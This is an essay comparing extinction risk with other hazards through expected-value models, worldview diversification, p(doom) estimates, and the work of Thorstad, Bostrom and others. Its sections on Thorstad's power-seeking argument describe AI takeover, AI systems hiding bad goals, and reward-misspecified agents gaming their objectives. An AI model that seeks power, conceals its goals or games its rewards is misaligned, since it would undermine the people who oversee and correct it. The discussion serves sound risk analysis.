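Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that the organisation uses today. They focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of both animals and humans. The organisation generally divides its funding among them by how credible it finds each one, without converting their aims into a common unit. It uses this approach because it gives large sums, and thinks smaller donors or those with firmer convictions can reasonably concentrate on one area.

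The example hazards show why the common unit matters. Suppose a funder gives 60% credence to a view on which only present lives count and 40% to a view on which $10^{18}$ future lives count too. As before, one unit of effort removes 20% of A or one millionth of D's probability. The best use of a unit is A on the first view, saving 20,000 lives, and D on the second, saving 1 million expected lives.

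If the funder multiplies each view's credence by the lives at stake and adds the results, D ranks first by a wide margin. It would still rank first if the view that includes future lives had only 5% credence, because 5% of 1 million is 50,000. With separate budgets, the funder spends 60 of 100 units on A and 40 on D, and this split would stay the same if the estimate of future lives rose to $10^{24}$.

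Coefficient Giving's main argument for dividing its money between worldviews is that some moral views have no common scale. People who disagree about whose welfare counts may disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much it matters. Coefficient Giving admits that this position is controversial and that dividing the money does not maximise impact by any single standard. It also argues from diminishing returns. After a funder has paid for the best projects under one worldview, the best remaining project under another may do more good.

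The diminishing-returns argument is weaker against the astronomical-stakes argument than it looks. If a unit spent on D does a million times as much good as a unit spent elsewhere, returns on D would have to fall by a factor of a million before the funder should spend elsewhere. Coefficient Giving accepts that the diminishing-returns argument has less force when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the others. So when the estimate of future lives is very large, the case for separate budgets depends mostly on the claim that the worldviews can't be compared.

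Fixed budgets also have a practical fault. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that a funder who never changes the shares can miss trades that would benefit every cause, because opportunities change from year to year. Suppose a unit spent on A saves 20,000 lives this year and 10,000 next year, while a unit spent on D removes one millionth of its probability this year and two millionths next year.

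| | A this year | D this year | A next year | D next year | Lives saved from A | Share of D removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 1.8 million | 120 millionths |
| After a trade | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2 million | 140 millionths |

The trade uses the same 200 units and does better by both standards. As one remedy, Sempere considers letting supporters of each worldview trade funding, as parties in a parliament might. Preventing extinction would not take up the whole budget, since supporters of the view that counts only present lives would agree only to trades that saved more of those lives.

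### A cross-cause model and attitudes to risk

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tries to compare global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks in one model. The model's first version used a Monte Carlo approach, in which the user supplies a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws from those ranges many times and averages the results. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that much of a project's expected value came from rare combinations of extreme values, even for fairly simple short-term projects.

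Those rare combinations can determine how work on existential risk ranks. A reader commented that the model drew 150,000 samples by default, whereas Rethink Priorities had said that it took billions to see existential-risk work dominate. The same problem would arise with hazard D. In 150,000 simulated futures, a one-in-a-million extinction has an 86% chance of never occurring, in which case the estimated expected loss would be zero. If it occurred once, the estimate would be nearly seven times too high.

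In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations. For each charitable fund, researchers estimate the good it does in six periods, the last of which begins 500 years from now. They repeat this for eight attitudes to risk. A worldview then assigns each period a weight between 0 and 1, and the fund's score is:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{6} w_t \, I_t$$

Here $I_t$ is the impact in period $t$, adjusted for moral weights and the chosen attitude to risk, and $w_t$ is the weight of that period. Suppose a health fund saves 10,000 lives soon, while a catastrophic-risk fund saves 1,000 expected lives in the first 500 years and 1 billion afterwards. If the period after 500 years has no weight, the health fund scores ten times as much. If that period has a weight of 1%, the catastrophic-risk fund scores about 1,000 times as much. The two funds score equally at a weight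 of just under one in 100,000. Rethink Priorities confirms that, other things equal, any weight meaningfully above zero puts a catastrophic-risk fund ahead.

The model doesn't send all the money to catastrophic risks, because it combines 14 worldviews, some of which give the distant future no weight. It combines them using nine methods, such as Nash bargaining, which treats the allocation as a negotiation over a shared budget. The software allocates an assumed \$200 million in steps of \$2 million and lowers a fund's score as it receives more. A reader who looked at the recommended split in May 2026 put animal welfare's share at 46%, which leaves at most 54% for catastrophic risks and global health together.

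Attitudes to risk can move extinction up or down. An earlier report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, compares three kinds of risk aversion:

- **Avoiding the worst** gives extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out. This favours work on D, since extinction is the worst outcome among the four hazards.
- **Difference-making risk aversion** gives extra weight to the chance that one's own effort achieves nothing or does harm. This favours A, because a unit of effort there helps people for certain, while a unit spent on D lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion.
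- **Ambiguity aversion** is a preference for actions whose chances of success are well known. This also tends to count against work on D, because nobody has a record of past human extinctions from which to estimate its probability.

The report found that campaigns to free hens from cages remained cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable kinds and levels of risk aversion it considered.

For a very risk-averse donor, a large future can even be a reason to avoid some work on extinction. In a reply to a reader, a Rethink Priorities staff member describes such a donor, who gives the period after 500 years a weight of 1%. The donor might avoid certain catastrophic-risk funds if those funds had a high enough chance of making existential risk worse, because permanent damage to the distant future would count heavily.

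The newer model also cuts the scores of all funds outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that an AI catastrophe or a transformed world makes their work pointless. The figure comes from informal conversations with several people and the judgement of one staff member, who acknowledges that no rigorous model supports it. Raising the cut to 90% gives AI safety little more money. It also lowers the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons too.

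## Does extinction still come first if only people alive today count?

If only people alive today count, whether extinction comes first depends on its probability. Extinction (hazard D) ranks last at one in a million, but it overtakes C once its probability passes 1 in 16,000, or about 0.006%. At 1%, its expected loss would be 80 million lives, 160 times that of C. Many people who put extinction first think its probability is at least 1%, so they would rank it first even without counting future lives.

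### Current estimates

People often use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something comparably bad. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates that run from almost zero to near certainty. The last column below converts each estimate into expected deaths among people alive today, assuming all of the probability is for extinction.

| Who | Estimate | Expected loss, present lives |
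|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | over 95% | over 7.6 billion |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 50% | 4 billion |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | 0.8–2 billion |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, March 2026 | about 3% | 240 million |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% | 30 million |
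| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | under 0.01% | under 800,000 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The Metaculus figure is AI's share of a 5% chance that humanity is extinct or nearly extinct by 2100. The others come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and Growiec and Prettner give no dates for them. The two say p(doom) usually refers to extinction this century, but their own definition also includes permanent loss of human control, which people could survive. They also call Toby Ord's estimates probabilities of extinction, although his 1 in 10 for AI covers every existential catastrophe. The Metaculus figure may be too low, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival lose nothing if nobody is left to score them.

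Most of the estimates are so far above the break-even probability of 1 in 16,000 that these differences don't affect the comparison with C. The superforecasters' figure is about 60 times the break-even probability, so extinction would rank above C even if only one in 50 of the outcomes they had in mind killed everyone. Only LeCun's estimate could be either above or below the break-even probability.

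Growiec and Prettner also break p(doom) into steps. Let $p_1$ be the probability that AI becomes better than people at every economically valuable task, and $p_2$ the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, $p_3$ is the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, $p_4$ is the probability that they come to do so later and the AI fails to correct them. People are safe after a takeover only if neither failure happens, which has a probability of $(1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)$, so:

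$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\right]$$

If every step has a probability of 50%, the result is 19%. If the first is 50% and the others are only 1% each, the result is 0.01%, or about 800,000 expected deaths if doom means extinction. That is still more than the 500,000 expected deaths from C, so someone can doubt nearly every step and still rank extinction first.

However, comparing real estimates of extinction with an invented figure for C is not quite fair. If a hazard that kills 100 million people had a 20% chance of happening instead of 0.5%, its expected loss would be 20 million lives, and extinction would need a probability of 0.25% to match it. On the superforecasters' estimate, extinction would still come first, but its expected loss would be only 1.5 times as large. So when only present lives count, extinction comes first on most published estimates, but a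 realistic change to another entry could displace it.

### An argument for a lower probability

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the best-known argument that AI will take over has a gap. According to that argument, people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and it will be much harder to give these systems good goals than bad ones that look acceptable. On this account, some of the badly designed systems will seek power over humans, and humanity will permanently lose control. The argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it.

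Thorstad distinguishes three claims that this idea can run together:

- Power would help an AI system achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many AI systems are therefore likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The takeover argument depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the first. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

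People who accept the third claim often point to cases where training produced the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking don't establish the third claim.

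GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can explain why mass harm is wrong, but it is weak evidence about a takeover because a far more capable system might act differently if it had a real chance to seize power. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals could have reason to hide them.

He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the third claim, but it could still be fairly likely. Someone who started at 3% would have to divide that probability by 480 before C ranked above extinction. His argument also applies only to AI systems that seek power themselves, so it is no reason to lower the chance that people use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone.

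### What the risk is worth in money

Even when extinction ranks first, preventing it may not be the best use of money. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and that \$1 billion of safety work reduces that risk by a hundredth. If the catastrophe is extinction and only present lives count, the \$1 billion saves 80,000 expected lives, at \$12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about \$4,000, so they save about three times as many lives per dollar. If the risk is 3% and the same money still reduces it by a hundredth, AI safety work saves a life for about \$420, far less than bednets. The two cost the same per life when the risk is about 0.3%.

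A donor choosing between charities therefore needs a fairly high probability of extinction to prefer AI safety, but a government may not. Suppose a country of 100 million people is willing to spend \$5 million to prevent one death among its citizens. If the risk of extinction is only 0.1%, the safety work costs \$12,500 per life saved worldwide. About one in 80 people alive is a citizen of that country, so the work costs \$1 million per citizen saved, which is worth paying even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. At a risk of one in a million, the cost would be \$1 billion per citizen, and the government should refuse to fund the work.

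Here the high value placed on each life makes the expected loss from extinction large even though its probability is modest. It doesn't move extinction up the ranking, because it raises the value of preventing deaths from B and C by the same factor. The order depends on each hazard's probability and death toll.

Growiec and Prettner study a related choice by imagining a planner who wants to maximise human welfare. Without advanced AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. With it, consumption grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example, but there is some chance that everyone dies at once. The planner's utility from consumption $C$ is:

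$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1 - \theta}$$

The number $\theta$ sets how quickly extra consumption stops adding to welfare. If $\theta$ is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise utility past a ceiling. The planner discounts future welfare at rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. At the main rate of 3%, about 95% of the value of a constant stream of welfare comes from the first century, so the result doesn't depend on an astronomical future. The planner still counts later generations, but gives them less weight the later they live.

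With 3% discounting and 30% growth, the highest extinction risk that the planner would accept is:

| Value of $\theta$ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 1 in 87,000 |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of $\theta$ above 1 and treat 1.5 as realistic. (One passage gives the middle result as 0.0028%, but this is apparently the decimal 0.0028, or 0.28%.) The acceptable risk is so low because AI could add little to these people's utility. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. That already puts utility at 99.5% of its ceiling, so the planner would be risking everything to gain the last 0.5%. If consumption were only 100 times that level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%.

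Growiec and Prettner then ask how much the planner would pay to remove the risk, a question they link to work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) and Charles Jones (2025). They use $\theta = 1$, which gives lower payments than their preferred values of $\theta$ would. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner would pay up to 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

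They also consider a much smaller risk, in which the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption but never exceeds one in a million. They report that, with the same discounting and growth, removing this risk is worth about 1% of consumption a year. But their formula gives at most about 0.1%, so the published figure seems to be for a risk ten times larger. Hazard D is smaller still, because its one-in-a-million chance comes only once. By the same formula, removing it is worth about 0.002% of consumption a year.

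Their claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even on LeCun's estimate has a similar problem. It assumes a 1% chance that AI has bad goals from the start and a 1% chance that good goals later fail, but both apply only after AI has taken over. Together they add up to a risk of about 2%, which is 200 times LeCun's upper figure. An immediate extinction risk of 0.01% would justify paying about 0.2% of consumption. That is still a very large sum worldwide, but the paper's most dramatic results hold only if the risk is several per cent or more.

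### The cost of delay

The comparison so far has covered only AI's dangers. If advanced AI could also cure diseases and slow ageing, some people it could have saved would die while it was delayed to make it safer. These deaths matter most on views that count only present people, because the people who would miss the treatments are alive today.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the trade-off from a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. That is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points.

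| Extinction risk that the delay removes | Present lives saved, on average | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 68 minutes |
| 1% | 80 million | 15 months |
| 10% | 800 million | 13 years |

If superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths, each of these delays could be twice as long. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, removing hazard D would justify a delay of about 160 years instead of 68 minutes. Safety work that causes no delay adds no deaths from waiting.

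Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when:

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

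The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. With a 3% discount rate, the limit falls to about 44%, still far above the 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's example, which uses the same rate. In their model, AI makes people richer when they are already close to the ceiling, while in Bostrom's it also saves them from dying. Their planner also counts the loss of later generations, which Bostrom leaves out. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk also rises greatly in a 2024 model by Jones once AI can reduce mortality.

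A more realistic choice is when to launch. Suppose the risk is 20% now and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18% and raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during that year, which is also 2.5%. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is short. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts it at about eight months, or 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting. If it starts at 1%, launching immediately is best in the model unless safety research is extraordinarily fast.

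These delays are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own terms. He assumes that people die at a constant rate and have an average of 40 years left, which implies 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three.

People alive today also differ in what they stand to gain. With the same formula and a 3% discount rate, someone who expects to live 10 more years would accept a risk of up to 76%, while someone who expects 60 more would accept up to 34%. Bostrom points out that the old and sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. In an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, risks of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own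 survival should accept even higher risks.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy on this basis. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development into secret or military projects. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can make much faster progress on safety once they can test the actual system.

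In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks Bostrom ignores what people want, including their concern for future generations. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom could reply that a model of people's interests can inform such a vote without replacing it. But if Haggstrom is right about what people want, the model leaves out some of what matters to them.

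Another critic, commenting on the forum copy of the paper, argues that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. In what appears to be his reply, Bostrom says he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may deserve some weight alongside others.

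## How does the order change with the assumed value of the future?

Extinction prevents $10^{16}$ future lives only if humanity would otherwise have lasted long enough to live them. Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate allows humanity another billion years, but something other than hazard D could end humanity much sooner, in which case D would prevent far fewer lives. In a model that David Thorstad uses to make this point, a 20% risk of extinction in every century is enough to move D from first place to joint last.

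### Period risk and cumulative risk

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century, and cumulative risk is the chance over the whole future. If every century carries the same risk $r$, humanity gets through $N$ centuries with a probability of $(1-r)^N$, so the cumulative risk is:

$$1-(1-r)^N$$

A risk of 1% per century comes to 63% over 100 centuries and to more than 99.99% over 1,000.

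Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Bostrom makes a huge change look small by ignoring this difference. (The journal *Ethics* published a later version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) The cut of $10^{-8}$ in Bostrom's first calculation saves $10^8$ lives only if it applies to cumulative risk, so humanity must end up with at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries. If the risk is constant, this requires:

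$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000} \geq 10^{-8}$$

The risk per century then can't be higher than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad doubts that anyone alive today can do much about the risk in a distant century, let alone in 10 million of them.

This objection assumes that risk stays about the same from century to century. If only this century is dangerous, cutting its risk by $10^{-8}$ does raise the chance of lasting a billion years by $10^{-8}$, as Bostrom says.

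### The Simple Model

To find out what a cut in this century's risk is worth, Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from what he calls the Simple Model. It comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as he acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Each century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, each century carries the same risk $r$, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the future is then:

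$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. Getting through it is worth $v$ for the century itself and $v(1-r)/r$ for everything afterwards, which add up to $v/r$. The gain is therefore:

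$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to cut, but it also shortens the future that people are trying to save. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, which is enormous but far less than $10^{16}$ lives.

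The result changes if the cut is a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of $d$ is worth $dv/r$, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% gains 5% of a century's value, while going from 2% to 1% gains half a century's value.

Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them or live better. If the second century is worth $2v$, the third $3v$ and so on, getting through this century is worth $v/r^2$, and cutting its risk by a fraction $f$ is worth:

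$$fr \times \frac{v}{r^2} = \frac{fv}{r}$$

Thorstad also models faster growth, in which the value of a century rises with the square or the cube of the time elapsed. The table gives the value, in centuries at today's value, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
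| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth raises every figure, but most where the risk is low. Thorstad concludes that people who stress how dangerous every century is weaken their own case for giving priority to extinction. Assuming that today's work lowers the risk forever doesn't help them much. In the Simple Model, with a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

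### Where hazard D ranks

Hazard D adds one in a million to this century's risk, so removing it is a fixed cut and the formula $dv/r$ applies. With 10 billion lives per century, D's expected loss is:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{10^{10}}{r} = \frac{10{,}000}{r}$$

| Constant risk per century | Expected loss from D | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50,000 | C, A, then B and D level |
| 10% | 100,000 | C, then A and D level, then B |
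| 2% | 500,000 | C and D level, then A, B |
| 1% | 1 million | D, C, A, B |
| 0.1% | 10 million | D, C, A, B |
| 1 in a million | 10 billion | D, C, A, B |

D overtakes C when the risk per century falls below 2%. Returning to the original figure of 10 billion lives requires a risk of one in a million in every century.

D can lose its place this easily only because its probability is so low. At a constant risk of 20%, extinction would still mean the loss of 50 billion expected lives, so its break-even probability against C is 1 in 100,000. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction this century would put the expected loss at 500 million lives, a thousand times that of C. The Simple Model therefore leaves extinction first on most published estimates of the risk from AI. But extinction no longer dominates, because a hazard certain to kill a billion people would now rank above a 1%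 chance of extinction.

### Background risk in a model of biosecurity

Thorstad shows how much difference background risk can make to a real cost estimate. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a \$250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They divided its cost $C$ by the life-years it would save:

$$\frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

Here $N$ is the number of biological catastrophes expected per century, $L$ is the number of life-years each would destroy, and $R$ is the 1% cut. The paper sets $L$ at $10^{16}$, which is 10 billion people living for a million years. At the lower end of its Model 1, $N$ is 0.005, so the programme saves 500 billion life-years at \$0.50 each.

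The value of $L$ assumes that nothing else will end humanity during those million years. Thorstad instead writes the total risk per century as $r$ and the biological part of it as $b$. If the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every century, the expected number of life-years saved is:

$$10^{12} \times \frac{0.01b}{r(r-0.01b)}$$

The $10^{12}$ is the number of life-years in one century. Since $b$ is usually much smaller than $r$, the total depends mainly on $1/r^2$. If the programme lowers the risk in this century only, the number of life-years saved is $10^{12} \times 0.01b/r$, which divides by $r$ once instead of twice.

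| Cost per life-year | Original | Lasting cut, $r$ = 20% | This century only, $r$ = 20% | This century only, $r$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | \$0.125–0.50 | \$50–200 | \$250–1,000 | \$25–50 |
| Model 2 | \$31–1,600 | \$12,500–625,000 | \$60,000–3.1 million | \$3,000–150,000 |
| Model 3 | \$18–50 | \$7,100–20,000 | \$35,000–100,000 | \$1,800–5,000 |

The three models differ in how they estimate $N$. Thorstad's tables list \$5.00 where his formulas give \$0.50, and \$13 where they give \$25. He compares these costs with about \$100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. At a risk of 20%, only the cheaper half of Model 1's range falls below that figure, and only if the cut in risk lasts forever. Many of the revised costs would still be acceptable to a government that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life.

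For a lasting cut in risk, the cost increase comes almost entirely from assuming a risk as high as 20% per century. At a constant risk of 1%, a lasting cut costs about the same per life-year as in the original model, because $1/r^2$ is then 10,000, the number of centuries that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. A cut in only this century's risk still costs about 100 times as much per life-year.

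### A smaller population

So far, we have assumed that each century holds 10 billion lives, but Thorstad thinks the number may fall well below that. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and the population shrinks in the long run if the average stays below about 2. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

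With 30 billion future lives and 8 billion present ones, D's expected loss is 38,000 lives, so it ranks last, behind B, even without any background risk. Deaths from B and C would also matter more than the example allows if the population never recovered, because the victims' descendants would be lost too.

Thorstad considers the objection that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population. He replies that births are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often don't keep their parents' views on family size. Ryan Greenblatt, in a discussion that Mathers (2025) began with *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, still expects natural selection to raise fertility eventually unless someone actively prevents it. He also points out that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group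 clearly opposes this. Neither the projection nor Thorstad's estimates include digital minds, though Thorstad accepts that minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

Even very optimistic models of space settlement depend on assumptions about how settlers behave. In one by Christian Tarsney, humanity starts to settle the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending \$1 million on preventing extinction then does more good than spending it on global health as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes one assumption, supposing that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on to the next star, five light-years away. The threshold then falls to about 0.15% per century.

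### The time of perils

The risk may not stay constant. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad agrees that this could make work on preventing extinction astronomically valuable, but only if the danger ends soon and very little risk remains afterwards.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, including this one, with a risk of $r$ in each, and that the risk per century is $s$ from then on. Getting through this century is then worth:

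$$v\,\frac{1-(1-r)^N}{r} + (1-r)^{N-1}\,v\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The part before the plus sign is the value of the dangerous centuries. The rest is the value of the safe centuries, multiplied by the chance of reaching them. D's expected loss is a millionth of the total. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period and 10 billion lives per century, it comes to:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
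|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1.4 million | 190,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 million | 13 million | 1.5 million | 52,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8 billion | 1.3 billion | 140 million | 230,000 |

If the danger ends after two centuries, D ranks first in every row. If it lasts for 50 centuries, D stays behind C in every row, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long. D would overtake C only if the later risk fell below about 1 in 2.5 million per century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

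Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a safer future too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But the largest countries already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as much to gain from safety as they do. For a country with 5%, the factor is 20, while the risk has to fall by a factor of thousands. Another reason is that settling other planets will protect humanity. That would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and an AI that could take over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars.

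Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is stronger. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so a sensible society would spend more and more on safety. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* similarly expects people to keep lowering the risk until further safety costs more than it is worth. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

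*High risk, low reward* leaves out the further possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, relies partly on this possibility. It distinguishes dangers that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that belong to a single transition. Building superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity survives the transition, it may not face the same danger again. A benevolent AI with no rivals might also control the other risks. The reply accepts that this may be unlikely, but gives 5–10% as a reasonable chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

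### Averaging over models

If nobody knows whether the risk will fall, an expected-value calculation should include both possibilities. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that the time-of-perils hypothesis matters even if it is improbable, because even a 1% chance of a vast future can make the expected loss from extinction very large.

Suppose someone is 99% confident in the Simple Model with a constant risk of 20%, and gives the remaining 1% to a future of $10^{16}$ lives. The expected loss from D is:

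$$0.99 \times 50{,}000 + 0.01 \times 10^{10} \approx 10^{8}$$

D ranks first again, with 200 times the expected loss of C. The 99% contributes almost nothing to the result. A credence of about 1 in 22,000 in the larger future would be enough to make D's expected loss equal to C's.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, reaches a similar 1% by supposing a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that humanity, after surviving one threat, reaches that state before something else kills it. Together these make the expected loss from extinction 100 times smaller than if survival guaranteed a long future. The blogger adds that even a short future could matter if enough people lived in it. At a risk of 20%, an average of 100 billion lives per century, ten times the number assumed here, would bring D level with C.

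Uncertainty about a constant risk has the same effect on a smaller scale. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares two estimates of the yearly chance of extinction: 0.1%, from the Stern Review on climate change, and a figure at least ten times lower, from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. These are roughly 10% and 1% per century, which imply futures worth about 10 and 100 centuries. If both estimates are equally credible, the correct method is to average the futures. This gives 55 centuries, most of it from the more optimistic estimate, and puts D's expected loss at 550,000 lives, just above C. Averaging the two risks first would give 5.5% per century, or about 18 centuries, and reduce D's expected loss to 180,000 lives.

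### Does the 1% rely on a small probability?

A 1% credence is not tiny. In the example, the chance that D happens and prevents a future of $10^{16}$ lives is $10^{-8}$, mainly because D's own probability is one in a million. If AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction, the same calculation would give 1 in 10,000. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to much smaller chances, such as a one-in-a-trillion chance that the number of happy minds could grow exponentially with the energy available. That argument depends on tiny probabilities, but D ranks above C without it.

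Thorstad's answer is that nobody has earned the 1%. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, published in December 2025, he argues that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes and give it a modest probability. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would happily put below $10^{-100}$. The time of perils is more plausible than that, he says, but the version that produces vast numbers combines four claims:

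- Existential risk is now very high, at perhaps 10–20% per century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000.
- It will then stay low for a million or even a billion years.

If each claim has a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 10,000. D's expected loss is then about 1 million lives, and it still ranks first. At 5% each, D's expected loss falls to about 110,000 and C ranks first. C and D have equal expected losses at about 8%, so whether D ranks first depends on judgements about which reasonable people could disagree.

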